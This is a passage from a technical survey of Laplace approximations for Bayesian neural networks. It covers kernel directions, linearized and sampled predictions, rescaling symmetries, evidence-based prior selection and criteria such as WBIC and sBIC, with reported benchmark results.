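| Plain ensemble | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.9% | 0.023 | 97.1% |

The last column is the area under the precision–recall curve for telling CIFAR-100 images from photographs of house numbers. On this measure and on accuracy, ten networks did better than one for both Laplace and variational inference. Ten reorderings of the same network would make exactly the same predictions as one, so the improvement comes from functional differences between the networks. Combining ten networks made calibration worse for Laplace but much better for variational inference.

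The discrepancies support the same conclusion, since single-network approximations were still farther from the reference than ten-network ones after symmetries were removed. The first two columns are not strictly comparable, because removing symmetries changes both distributions. The reference is a collection of trained networks, not a sample from the exact posterior, so the ensemble scores zero because its members come from the same training procedure.

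Laurent and colleagues checked whether independent training runs often found the same function with the hidden units in a different order, by measuring how much pairs of 1,000 ResNet-18 networks disagreed in their predictions. On CIFAR-100 test images, the disagreement varied very little from pair to pair, so nearly identical networks must be extremely rare. This is compatible with the low barriers that Rossi and colleagues found, because aligned networks can lie in one connected region and still disagree about individual images. Functional differences therefore matter more for predictive uncertainty than permutations do, which mainly affect the evidence and the fitting of q.

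A close match to the distribution of trained weights does not guarantee good predictions. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the ten-network Laplace approximation had an MMD of 0.5, the lowest of any method except the plain ensemble. Its accuracy was 34.4%, compared with 65.4% for the ensemble.

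## Predictions from a Gaussian over weights

To get error bars from a Gaussian over weights, we have to turn it into a distribution over outputs. Sampled Laplace draws weight vectors from the Gaussian, runs the network with each and averages the predictions. Linearized Laplace uses the same Gaussian but replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the trained weights ŵ, f(ŵ, x) + J(x)(w − ŵ), where J(x) is again the Jacobian. Linearized Laplace usually predicts much better, even though the expansion is a further approximation. In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) trained a 44,000-weight convolutional network that classified 98.8% of MNIST test digits correctly. Averaging over weights sampled from its Laplace Gaussian reduced accuracy to 15.7%, little better than guessing. With the same prior precision, the linearized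 network reached 93.0%.

### Directions that change the training outputs

Roy and colleagues explain the difference by splitting weight space into two parts. The kernel contains every direction t with J(x)t = 0 for all training inputs, so an infinitesimal step along it leaves the training outputs unchanged. The image contains the directions perpendicular to the kernel, and a step along any of them changes at least one training output. Every draw from the Gaussian is then a sum

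w = ŵ + w_im + w_ker.

Since the data add no curvature in the kernel, w_ker has the prior's variance, 1/λ, in every direction.

For a training input x, J(x)w_ker is zero, so adding w_ker to the weights doesn't change the linearized network's output, however long w_ker is. The real network's output stays the same only for infinitesimal steps, because the weights that share the same training outputs usually form a curved surface, and a straight step along a kernel direction leaves that surface.

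J(x)w_ker can be nonzero on new inputs. For example, a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every training image lies in the kernel, but it affects the output on a new image where that pixel isn't black. Such directions widen the linearized error bars on unfamiliar inputs, whereas directions tangent to a symmetry orbit don't, because they leave the output unchanged on every input.

The split is less sharp in practice than in the theory, which assumes more weights than training outputs. The standard MNIST training set has 60,000 images and ten classes, so it has 600,000 outputs, far more than the network's 44,000 weights. The network's exact kernel may therefore be small. However, a direction with positive curvature far below λ also has a variance close to 1/λ and causes the same problem. For this network, Roy and colleagues computed a 2,000-dimensional approximation to the curvature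 and gave all remaining directions the prior variance.

### A sample that leaves the curve

In the earlier example of the two-weight unit a·ReLU(bx), with λ = 25, κ = 50,000 and β = 1, the data determine the product ab to within about 0.0045. The Gauss–Newton version of the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.2 along the kernel direction, which is the tangent (1, −1).

Now draw a sample exactly one standard deviation along the tangent, with no displacement across it:

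| | a | b | Slope of the output | Data part of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP solution | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.9995 | 0.006 |
| Sample, linearized network | 1.141 | 0.858 | 0.9995 | 0.006 |
| Sample, real network | 1.141 | 0.858 | 0.9795 | 10.5 |
| Nearby point on the orbit | 1.151 | 0.868 | 0.9995 | 0.006 |

The real network's slope is off by more than four times the standard deviation that the data allow, and the likelihood falls by a factor of about 36,000. Adding 0.01 to each weight would put the sample back on the orbit and restore the fit.

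The error grows with the number of kernel directions. In a linear network with one input, one output and M hidden units, the second-order part of the slope is Σδaᵢδbᵢ, where δaᵢ and δbᵢ are the weight displacements. Nearly all of these displacements have variance 1/λ, so the sum has a standard deviation of about √M/λ. For 100 units this is 0.4, about 90 times the standard deviation of 0.0045 that the linearized network gives. Sampling therefore loses most of what the network learned about the slope, although each weight moves by only about 0.2.

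Raising the prior precision λ after training shrinks the error, but it also shrinks the extra uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Reducing the error from 0.4 to 0.0045 requires a λ of about 2,200, which cuts the standard deviation of an unconstrained weight from 0.2 to 0.02. Roy and colleagues had to use a large prior precision to get meaningful samples on CIFAR-10, and they note that this reduces predictive uncertainty to almost nothing.

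### Testing the explanation

If kernel directions cause the poor fit, shrinking the kernel should improve it. Roy and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a convolutional network small enough that they could compute the full Gauss–Newton matrix. The number of training examples limits the rank of this matrix, so they computed it from subsets of the data of different sizes. They then sampled weights from each resulting Gaussian and measured training accuracy. Larger subsets raised the rank and shrank the kernel, and the sampled networks fitted better.

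This is consistent with the explanation but does not isolate it, because each added example also raises the curvature in directions already in the image, so the Gaussian narrows there too. More direct evidence comes from a regression on a sine curve, where the researchers sampled the kernel and image parts of the Gaussian separately. The excess uncertainty at the training data came from the kernel part.

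Bad samples can come from asymmetry in the loss as well as from kernel directions. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) shows a logistic regression with two weights on separable data, where the Gaussian puts substantial probability on poor classifiers. The model has no hidden units and its output before the logistic function is already linear in the weights, so linearization changes nothing. The error arises because the loss is nearly flat towards more confident correct answers and steep towards wrong ones, while the symmetric Gaussian extends equally far in both directions.

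Saturated predictions can also make image directions behave like kernel directions. Under the logistic loss, an example contributes p(1 − p) times the squared derivative of its output to the curvature, where p is the predicted probability. At an output of 10, p(1 − p) is about 0.000045, so 50,000 such examples with derivative 1 add only 2.3 to a prior precision of 25. The data then barely constrain the Gaussian along a direction that changes every training output. Moving along that direction still changes the linearized network's outputs, so linearized Laplace can lose accuracy.

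### A random walk that follows the curvature

Roy and colleagues also propose a way to sample weights for the real network without linearizing it. Their Laplace diffusion is a random walk that starts at the trained weights. At each step it

- computes the leading eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix at the current weights,
- draws a random displacement along those eigenvectors, with standard deviation proportional to 1/√(hᵢ + λ), and
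- takes a small step and recomputes the matrix.

Linearized Laplace corresponds to taking the whole walk in a single step. The implementation leaves out a drift term that depends on how the matrix changes, because calculating that term takes a lot of compute.

For the two-weight unit, the image direction at (a, b) is (b, a). A walk that starts at a balanced point therefore stays on the line a = b, where it varies only the product, by about 0.0045, and never moves along the orbit. This describes the posterior over weights incompletely, but the omitted movement does not change the function. The omission matters for weights that have no effect on the network's outputs for the training data. If a pixel is black in every training image, a weight attached to it keeps its trained value during the walk as long as its curvature stays zero, so the weight adds no uncertainty when the pixel is lit in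 a new image.

The comparison used the MNIST network, the same architecture on FashionMNIST, and a residual network with about 270,000 weights on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy, followed by negative log-likelihood (lower is better):

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 98.8%, 0.042 | 90.4%, 0.279 | 91.3%, 0.333 |
| Sampled Laplace | 15.7%, 3.669 | 9.8%, 4.507 | 71.7%, 0.997 |
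| Linearized Laplace | 93.0%, 0.295 | 86.2%, 0.423 | 86.3%, 0.614 |
| Laplace diffusion | 98.6%, 0.040 | 90.6%, 0.275 | 88.9%, 0.403 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 98.7%, 0.047 | 90.1%, 0.280 | 89.9%, 0.343 |

The diffusion repairs the fit, which supports the geometric explanation. Its advantage over linearized Laplace is harder to judge, because the researchers tuned the prior precision for sampled Laplace and used the same value for the other two. The diffusion also does not clearly improve on using no posterior. On CIFAR-10, the trained network alone had a better likelihood than the diffusion and was better at telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). The probability that a random SVHN image got a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 image was 0.878 for the trained network, 0.862 for the diffusion, 0.854 for linearized Laplace and 0.599 for sampled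 Laplace.

The method requires a lot of computation and memory. With k eigenvectors and d weights, each decomposition takes time proportional to dk² and memory proportional to dk. The CIFAR-10 runs used k = 5,000, which required storing about 1.4 billion numbers for a network of 270,000 weights. Every sample requires a new decomposition at each step, whereas the ordinary Laplace approximation requires only one in total. Replacing the matrix with a diagonal or block-diagonal one would reduce computation but break the invariance that motivates the method.

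### Sampling along the loss surface

Bergamin and colleagues keep the ordinary Laplace Gaussian but change how a draw becomes a weight vector. They treat the regularized loss V as the height of a landscape over weight space and measure distance along its surface. This corresponds to the metric

M(w) = I + ∇V(w)∇V(w)ᵀ,

under which steps that change the loss are long and level steps keep their ordinary length. A draw v from the Gaussian serves as the initial velocity of a path that starts at the MAP solution and goes as straight as the surface allows. The sample is the point where the path arrives after one unit of time. The path c(t) solves

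c̈ = −∇V · (ċᵀHċ) / (1 + ‖∇V‖²),

where dots are time derivatives and H is the Hessian of V at the current point. Where the loss curves upwards along the direction of travel, the acceleration points downhill and turns the path back towards low loss.

The path has constant speed on the surface, and the surface is level at the MAP solution, so the path's total length is ‖v‖. The loss can therefore rise by at most ‖v‖. For the draw of length 0.2 in the two-weight example, the rise is at most 0.2, while the straight step raises the regularized loss by 11.

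The same limit applies across the orbit, where the Gaussian was already accurate. A typical draw in that direction has length 0.003 and should raise the loss by about ½. A path of that length on the surface can raise the loss by at most 0.003, so it stops early and the product varies about 13 times less than the data allow. This fits the researchers' observation that paths computed on all the data can stay too close to the trained network, particularly with the linearized loss. They suggest computing each path on a different random batch, which adds variation.

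For a convolutional network trained on 5,000 MNIST images, they obtained these results:

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 95.0% | 0.167 | 0.011 |
| Sampled Laplace | 88.7% | 0.871 | 0.421 |
| Linearized Laplace | 94.9% | 0.204 | 0.063 |
| Riemannian Laplace | 96.7% | 0.115 | 0.025 |
| Riemannian Laplace, linearized | 95.4% | 0.149 | 0.007 |

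On six small classification datasets, Riemannian Laplace also had a lower average negative log-likelihood than both sampled and linearized Laplace. It was less sensitive to the prior. On an artificial two-class problem, leaving the prior precision untuned raised the negative log-likelihood of linearized Laplace from 0.325 to 0.403, while Riemannian Laplace stayed at about 0.29.

Each sample requires solving a differential equation, with a gradient and a Hessian–vector product at every solver step. The computation grows in proportion to the number of training examples, and larger networks need more steps. The experiments used a small network for this reason. Computing each path from 1,000 images instead of 5,000 saved time, but on MNIST it raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.115 to 0.170, about the same as the trained network alone.

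### What linearization does not repair

Linearization restores the fit to the training data, but its error bars on unfamiliar inputs still depend on the prior precision and on the point of the orbit that training reached. Give the two-weight unit a second input z with incoming weight c, so that it computes a·ReLU(bx + cz), and suppose z was zero in every training example. The data do not constrain c, and weight decay sets it to zero. For a test input with z = 1 and x > 0, the derivative of the output with respect to c is a. The uncertainty in c therefore adds a standard deviation of a/√λ to the linearized prediction:

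| Weights a and b | λ = 25 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Every row represents the same function, and no amount of training data with z = 0 would give a reason to prefer one entry over another. Balancing the weights first selects the top row, but λ must still be chosen. Normalized weights have no balanced point, so the prior has to adapt to their length instead.

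Like any single Gaussian, linearized Laplace also misses other modes that fit the data equally well with a different function.

### Last-layer Laplace

If only the final weight matrix W is uncertain, the network's outputs before the softmax are Wφ(x), where φ(x) is the fixed vector of activations in the last hidden layer. These outputs are linear in W, so the first-order expansion is exact, and sampled and linearized Laplace give the same predictions. There are still kernel directions, such as adding the same vector to the weights of every class, which shifts all outputs equally and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. This orbit is a straight line, so a sample that moves along it keeps its predictions.

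Two errors remain. The Gaussian can still be a poor fit to the skewed classification loss, as in the logistic regression with two weights. And the method leaves out all uncertainty about the features. For a single output, the variance on a new input is

φ(x)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹φ(x),

where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix of the last layer. This is large only if φ(x) points in a direction that the training features rarely cover. If the earlier layers map an unfamiliar image to familiar features, its error bar is as small as that of a training image.

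### Comparisons with ensembles and other methods

*Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) compares several families of methods on CIFAR-100, averaging over five independently trained checkpoints. Temperature scaling, the simplest, divides the outputs by a single number fitted on held-out data. Dropout switches off random units at prediction time. David's tubular method samples the real network but perturbs its weights only along 30 directions of high curvature, around points on a path through low-loss weights. The last column shows how well each method detects SVHN images, measured by the same probability as above.

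| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | SVHN detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 74.3% | 1.040 | 0.096 | 0.849 |
| Temperature scaling | 74.3% | 0.960 | 0.028 | 0.870 |
| Last-layer Laplace, sampled | 72.4% | 1.356 | 0.262 | 0.874 |
| Last-layer Laplace, linearized | 73.9% | 1.492 | 0.368 | 0.903 |
| Linearized Laplace, all weights, 30 directions | 74.3% | 0.985 | 0.041 | 0.843 |
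| Tubular Laplace | 74.4% | 0.951 | 0.013 | 0.867 |
| Dropout | 74.2% | 0.953 | 0.048 | 0.780 |
| Ensemble | 77.9% | 0.805 | 0.017 | 0.862 |

The ensemble had the best accuracy and likelihood but required five training runs. Last-layer Laplace had the worst calibration but was best at detecting unfamiliar images. A method can do both because detection depends only on how it ranks images, while calibration depends on the size of the predicted probabilities. The linearized version must be underconfident, since overconfidence by 0.368 at 73.9% accuracy would require average confidence above 100%.

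The two last-layer rows should agree in theory, so their difference comes from the implementation, for example from differences in averaging the softmax outputs, and is not evidence about linearization. The prior precision also strongly affects the results. David chose it by maximizing the evidence. When he chose it by validation likelihood instead, the value was 10,000 for both versions, the Gaussian shrank almost to a point, and the predictions were effectively those of the trained network.

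The tubular results fit the kernel explanation, because sampling the real network does no harm once the perturbation is restricted to a few directions. They do not show that the choice of directions matters, since 30 random directions in a control with the same prior gave a slightly better likelihood than the high-curvature ones, though worse calibration. The sampling error grows with the number of unconstrained directions, so any set of 30 may be small enough to avoid it. The curved path added little on CIFAR-100, where most of the gain came from perturbations around the trained weights alone.

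Temperature scaling alone achieves much of what these methods do. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it lowered the calibration error from 0.234 to 0.118, the same as tubular Laplace and close to the ensemble's 0.114. On ImageNet, it had better likelihood and calibration than tubular Laplace. But it applies the same temperature to every input, so it cannot reflect that some inputs are less familiar than others. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes ensembles as the de facto gold standard but adds that their apparent advantage narrows once the individual members are calibrated.

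Ensembles also did better than last-layer Laplace in a much larger model, a robot controller with 550 million weights. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares the two methods by how closely their uncertainty scores track the robot's failure rate. The score from two independently trained networks tracked it much more closely than the score from one network paired with a sample from its last-layer Gaussian. Fitting that Gaussian took about five hours per checkpoint, longer than training the ensemble. The Gaussian had a diagonal covariance, so the experiment tests one of the crudest forms of Laplace.

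*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tests an ensemble that uses fewer resources because its members share most of their weights. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the members hardly disagreed, and calibration was only marginally better than a single network's. A full ensemble did best, but its calibration error rose from 0.007 on ordinary test images to 0.206 on the most heavily corrupted ones.

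Neither David nor Roy and colleagues include Markov chain Monte Carlo in their comparisons. Their results rank practical methods by predictive quality and do not measure how close each comes to the exact posterior. Murfet and colleagues did compare Laplace with Markov chain Monte Carlo, but only in small networks, where Laplace predicted far worse than sampling.

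## Choosing the prior and comparing models by the evidence

Every error bar from a Gaussian over weights depends on the prior precision λ. One can choose λ from the training data alone by computing the Laplace evidence for a range of values and keeping the value that maximizes it. Comparing the maximum evidence of several architectures also ranks them without a validation set. For ReLU networks, however, the Laplace evidence changes when the weights move along a rescaling orbit, even though the network's function stays the same.

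### Fitting the precision and ranking architectures

In the Laplace formula for log p(D), the norm term, (λ/2)‖ŵ‖², penalizes a large λ and the curvature term, ½ Σᵢ log(1 + hᵢ/λ), penalizes a small one, so the best value lies in between. Once the curvatures hᵢ are known, trying another λ takes almost no computation. Software packages automate this procedure, including the one released with *Laplace Redux* and the newer *laplax* (2025). *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2026) uses the same procedure to choose network architectures, with one isotropic prior over all weights.

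If λ changes only after training, the trained weights are generally not the MAP solution for the new prior. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, therefore adjust λ during training. In their image experiments, they recomputed the curvature every ten epochs and then took 100 gradient steps on the log evidence, with a separate precision for each layer. With KFAC, this roughly doubled the training time. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network reached 80.5% accuracy with this method and 77.4% with a precision chosen by cross-validation. The method matched or beat cross-validated Bayesian methods on six of eight small regression datasets. On yacht resistance, the version using the full Gauss–Newton matrix did much worse, with a negative log-likelihood of 5.89 against 1.01 for cross-validated Laplace.

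They also ranked about 40 architectures per dataset. The rank correlation between evidence and test accuracy was 97% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but 69% on FashionMNIST, where the evidence was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one. The CIFAR networks had widths from 2 to 64 and depths from 1 to 110, so many of the comparisons were easy.

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, object that even the exact evidence measures something different from test accuracy. The log evidence is the sum of each example's log probability given the examples before it, so early predictions, made when the posterior is still close to the prior, count as much as late ones. In one test, they drew 100 points from a sum of sines and cosines with nine frequencies. A model with three frequencies had a log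 evidence of 53.8, compared with 28.9 for the nine-frequency model, although the larger model predicted new points better once it had seen about 50. When they left out the terms for the first 85 points, the nine-frequency model scored higher.

In another example, they observe the sine of an unknown number w plus noise, with a uniform prior on w between −α and α. A wider prior covers more periods of the sine and so more equally good values of w, which keeps the exact evidence roughly constant. The Laplace approximation counts only one mode, so its estimate falls in proportion to 1/α and wrongly favours a narrow prior.

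Lotfi and colleagues also write that the Laplace evidence heavily penalizes models with many parameters. That is true of the Bayesian information criterion, but in the Laplace formula a weight that the data do not constrain has hᵢ = 0 and adds no penalty.

### How the estimate changes along an orbit

The exact evidence integrates over all weights, so it does not depend on which weights training found. The Laplace estimate expands around one point, and Pal and Rai show that the estimate changes when that point moves along a rescaling orbit. A rescaling v = Sw, where S is a diagonal matrix of positive factors, divides the derivatives of the outputs by the same factors, so the Gauss–Newton matrix G becomes S⁻¹GS⁻¹. The prior's contribution λI stays the same, so the sum G + λI does not transform as G does. The norm ‖w‖² also changes.

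In the one-unit model a·ReLU(bx) with positive weights and inputs, G has a single nonzero eigenvalue, κq, where q = a² + b². Apart from the likelihood, which is constant on the orbit, the log evidence is

½ log(λ/(κq + λ)) − λq/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ² + κqλ − κ = 0, so the selected precision is

λ* = ½(−κq + √(κ²q² + 4κ)).

When the data determine the product ab sharply, this is close to 1/q. The table evaluates it for κ = 50,000. The last column gives the standard deviation a/√λ* of the linearized network's prediction at z = 1, where z is the input that was zero in every training example.

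| Weights a and b | q | Selected λ | Change in log evidence | Error bar at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 4.25 | 0.24 | −0.75 | 4.1 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.010 | −3.9 | 100 |

With λ fixed, moving from the first row to the last made the error bar ten times wider. With λ chosen by the evidence, the same move makes it about 70 times wider, because the longer weight vector also lowers the selected precision.

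The exact evidence, found by integrating along the orbit, is proportional to λK₀(λβ), where the factor λ comes from the prior's normalizing constant. For β = 1, it is highest at λ ≈ 0.6. The balanced weights give the closest value, 0.5, while the value in the last row is about 60 times too small.

Giving each layer its own prior precision, as Immer and colleagues do, removes part of the problem. Changing the precisions of the two adjacent layers can compensate for rescaling every unit in a layer by the same factor, but not for rescaling by factors that differ from unit to unit.

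### Rescaled copies of trained networks

Pal and Rai measured the effect on a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units and 87.7% test accuracy on FashionMNIST. They made 20 copies by rescaling every hidden unit with an independent random factor whose logarithm had mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1. The copies' outputs agreed to within 0.00001. For each copy, they fitted a diagonal Laplace approximation to all weights, chose one λ by the evidence, and predicted with the linearized network.

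The largest selected precision was 4.14 times the smallest. The log evidence varied by about 35,000 nats, and the predicted probability of a given class for the same test image differed by up to 0.26 between copies. The correlation between the selected log precision and the squared norm of the weights was −0.97, consistent with the relation λ* ≈ 1/q in the one-unit model. Accuracy hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points.

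These differences are larger than those between independent training runs. Over 20 runs with the same architecture and procedure, the standard deviation of the log evidence was 884 nats, compared with 8,900 across the rescaled copies, and that of the log precision was 0.016, compared with 0.356. But the squared norm also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.7 compared with 1,016. Training with the same procedure therefore produces similar scales each time, which may be why evidence rankings such as those of Immer and colleagues can work. Differences in scale are more likely to distort comparisons between networks trained with different optimizers, initializations or amounts of weight decay.

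To test whether rescaling can change which model wins, Pal and Rai trained fully connected networks of widths 64 and 128 on CIFAR-10. They made 20 rescaled copies of each at three strengths σ and compared all 400 pairs:

| σ | Log evidence, width 64 | Log evidence, width 128 | Width 128 wins, both at σ | Width 128 wins, only width 64 at σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −110,600 | −121,700 | 0% | 0% |
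| 0.5 | −119,300 | −136,400 | 0% | 19.8% |
| 1 | −160,600 | −214,300 | 0.2% | 100% |

In the last column, the wider network stays at σ = 0.25. When both networks are rescaled equally, the narrower one nearly always ranks higher, because the wider one's evidence falls further. Unequal rescaling can reverse the ranking in every pair, even though it leaves every network's predictions unchanged. The permutation correction, 291 nats for one hidden layer of these widths, is small in comparison. The experiment tests whether the ranking is stable, not which width predicts better.

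### Moving to a canonical point first

Pal and Rai's repair is to move every network to an agreed point on its orbit before fitting the Gaussian. For each hidden unit, let s be the norm of its incoming weights, including the bias, and t the norm of its outgoing weights. A number γ between 0 and 1 defines the canonical point through the condition

s^(1−γ) = t^γ.

At γ = ½ the two norms are equal, which is the balanced point. At γ = 0 every incoming norm is 1, and at γ = 1 every outgoing norm is 1. The procedure is:

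1. For one unit, compute the factor α = t^γ / s^(1−γ).
2. Multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weights by α, so that the unit satisfies the condition.
3. Continue through all hidden units, and repeat the sweep until every factor is close to 1, since changing one unit alters the norms of its neighbours.
4. Fit the ordinary Laplace approximation at the resulting weights and choose λ by the evidence.
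5. Repeat for several values of γ and keep the one with the highest evidence.

If the canonical point is unique, all weights on an orbit lead to the same point and hence to the same results. Pal and Rai also prove this in the original coordinates, which shows what prior the method implies. Let w̄ be the canonical point and write w = Tw̄, with T diagonal. The penalty λ‖w̄‖² equals wᵀΛw with Λ = λT⁻², so an isotropic prior at w̄ corresponds to a separate precision for each weight at w. For the rescaled weights Sw, the canonical point is the same and T becomes ST. Λ therefore becomes S⁻¹ΛS⁻¹, exactly as the curvature matrix does. With a general precision matrix, the log evidence is

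log p(D | w) − ½wᵀΛw − ½ log det(G + Λ) + ½ log det Λ.

None of its parts now depends on S:

- The likelihood stays the same because the function does.
- In the penalty, (Sw)ᵀS⁻¹ΛS⁻¹(Sw) equals wᵀΛw.
- Both determinants are multiplied by det(S)⁻², and these factors cancel.

The selected λ is then the same everywhere on the orbit, and so are the linearized error bars, because of the same cancellation as with separate precisions for normalized groups. Pal and Rai show that KFAC curvature transforms by the same rule, so the proof also applies to KFAC.

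On the FashionMNIST copies, canonicalization reduced the spread in log evidence from about 35,000 nats to less than 0.02. Selecting γ by the evidence gave a value of 0.25 and a calibration error of 0.039, compared with an average of 0.068 for the uncorrected copies. The researchers had deliberately unbalanced those copies, so the comparison does not measure the benefit for a network as trained.

The convolutional network on CIFAR-10 provides that measurement. It had four convolutional layers and no normalization, and Pal and Rai trained it with Adam and a small weight-decay coefficient of 0.00001. They imposed no rescaling. Averages over three training runs were:

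| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace at the trained weights | 77.4% | 52.6% | 0.877 | 0.248 |
| Laplace at the canonical point | 77.3% | 64.3% | 0.734 | 0.130 |

In both rows the calibration error equals the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, so the network is still underconfident after the repair, but by about half as much. The evidence was highest at the balanced point in all three runs.

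For three ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, Pal and Rai applied the method only to the last layer, because the networks contain batch normalization. It made almost no difference at the trained weights. For ResNet-101, the log evidence was −11,020 before balancing and −11,019 after, and the negative log-likelihood was 0.7065 both times. After random rescaling, the uncorrected method gave an average log evidence of −33,887 and an average negative log-likelihood of 1.073.

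### The canonical point as a choice of prior

Invariance does not determine γ, because every value gives results that are constant on the orbit. In the one-unit model, the condition gives incoming weight β^γ and outgoing weight β^(1−γ). For a slope of β = 9, setting γ = ½ makes both weights 3, and the selected λ is about 0.056. With γ = 0, the weights are 1 and 9, the selected λ is 0.012, and the error bar for the unfamiliar input z is 81 instead of 13. Choosing γ therefore amounts to choosing a prior, as Pal and Rai acknowledge.

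Selecting γ by the evidence is also harder to justify than selecting λ. The penalty's slope along the orbit is zero at the balanced point but generally not at other canonical points, and the Laplace formula leaves it out. For a fixed λ, the isotropic prior has one exact evidence whatever γ is, so the values computed at different γ are different estimates of the same quantity. Pal and Rai instead interpret each γ as a separate prior, but the precision matrix of that prior depends on the trained weights. A higher score at γ = 0.25 than at γ = ½ is therefore weak grounds for preferring γ = 0.25.

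Convergence is a smaller concern. For γ = 0 and γ = 1, a single sweep is enough. Among the values that need repeated sweeps, only γ = ½ has a convergence proof, but Pal and Rai's runs always converged within 200 sweeps. They credit the proof to Lawrence Saul.

### Coordinates and the Laplace approximation

Rescaling moves the weights to another point in the same coordinates. Describing the same model in different coordinates also changes the Laplace estimate. In *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation*, MacKay (1998) compares parameterizing probabilities directly with parameterizing them through the inputs of a softmax function, and shows that the softmax coordinates can improve the approximation.

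A coin whose probability of heads, p, has a uniform prior illustrates the effect. The softmax coordinate for two outcomes is the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Changing to this coordinate multiplies the posterior density by p(1 − p), which moves its peak after k heads in n tosses from p = k/n to p = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

| Data | Exact evidence | Laplace in p | Laplace in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 heads in 3 tosses | 0.083 | 0.101 | 0.079 |
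| 3 heads in 3 tosses | 0.250 | not defined | 0.230 |

After three heads, the density over p is highest at the boundary p = 1, where the slope is not zero, so the Gaussian expansion does not apply. The density over the log odds always peaks in the interior.

A linear change of coordinates has no such effect if the prior is transformed too, because the determinants cancel as in the proof above. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) examine a nonlinear change in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*. They use weight normalization, which writes each weight vector as a length times a direction. Recomputing the Laplace evidence of one trained network in these coordinates lowered it from −212.7 to −227.1, although the likelihood term stayed at −143.4. They warn that such shifts could reverse a comparison between models.

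Their remedy is to transform the unit of distance in weight space along with the weights, so that the calculation gives the original value in any coordinates. This does not show that the original coordinates were a good choice. In the coin example, the remedy would give 0.101 again in log odds, even though the ordinary calculation in log odds is more accurate.

### WBIC and sBIC

Canonicalization does not correct the large-sample error at degenerate minima, where the learning coefficient ℓ replaces half the parameter count. Pal and Rai acknowledge this limitation and point to two criteria designed for models with such minima. Neither criterion expands around a trained weight vector, so the vector's position on its symmetry orbit does not affect the result.

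Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) is the average of nL(w) over the tempered posterior at t = 1/log n. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* proves that for any dataset exactly one value of t makes this average equal to −log p(D), and that this value approaches 1/log n as n grows. At finite n, WBIC can overestimate or underestimate −log p(D).

For the linear unit abx with true slope zero, λ = 1 and a million examples, WBIC gives 5.8 relative to a perfect fit, while the exact value of −log p(D) is 5.1. WBIC slightly underestimates the evidence here, but it is much closer than the Bayesian information criterion or the Laplace approximation.

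Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2015), in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, find the opposite error. WBIC generally performs adequately with informative priors in their study, but it can systematically overestimate the evidence, particularly in small samples. A vague prior can cause this even in a model with one weight. Suppose the likelihood peaks at zero with curvature 1 per example, and n = 100. With λ = 1, the exact penalty is 2.31 and WBIC gives 2.20. With λ = 0.01, the exact penalty doubles to 4.61, but WBIC gives only 2.30, because the prior hardly affects the average that WBIC computes. These errors add up in a model with many such weights.

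WBIC also requires samples from the whole tempered posterior. This is a serious obstacle for large networks, because samplers have had difficulty exploring even the neighbourhood of one solution.

The method in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) avoids sampling but requires knowing in advance how ℓ depends on the distribution that generated the data. Their example is a mixture of two normal distributions with three parameters, the two unknown means and the unknown mixing weight. ℓ is 3/2, half the parameter count, if the data come from two components, and 3/4 if they come from a single normal distribution. In simulations of these two cases, twice the difference between the log evidence and the true distribution's log likelihood had slopes of −2.98 and −1.62 against log n, close to the predicted −3 and −1.5.

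One cannot simply estimate the distribution and look up its ℓ, because ℓ jumps. A fitted mixture almost always has two slightly different components, which gives 3/2 even when the truth has one. Drton and Plummer's criterion, sBIC, instead averages over the possible truths. Let Lᵢⱼ be the approximate evidence of model i if the truth lies in the simpler model j, which is the maximized likelihood times n^(−ℓᵢⱼ), with a logarithmic factor for the multiplicity. With equal prior probabilities for the models, the score Lᵢ satisfies

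Lᵢ = Σⱼ LᵢⱼLⱼ / Σⱼ Lⱼ,

where j runs over model i and all models contained in it. The unknown score appears on both sides, but *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation* (2024) notes that the system of equations has a unique solution.

For the mixture with n = 100, ordinary BIC always subtracts 6.9 from the log-likelihood of the two-component model, whereas the sBIC penalty increases with the data's support for the second component. If the second component does not improve the fit, sBIC subtracts 3.7, close to the 3.5 that is correct for a single component. If the second component raises the log-likelihood by 10, sBIC subtracts 6.8.

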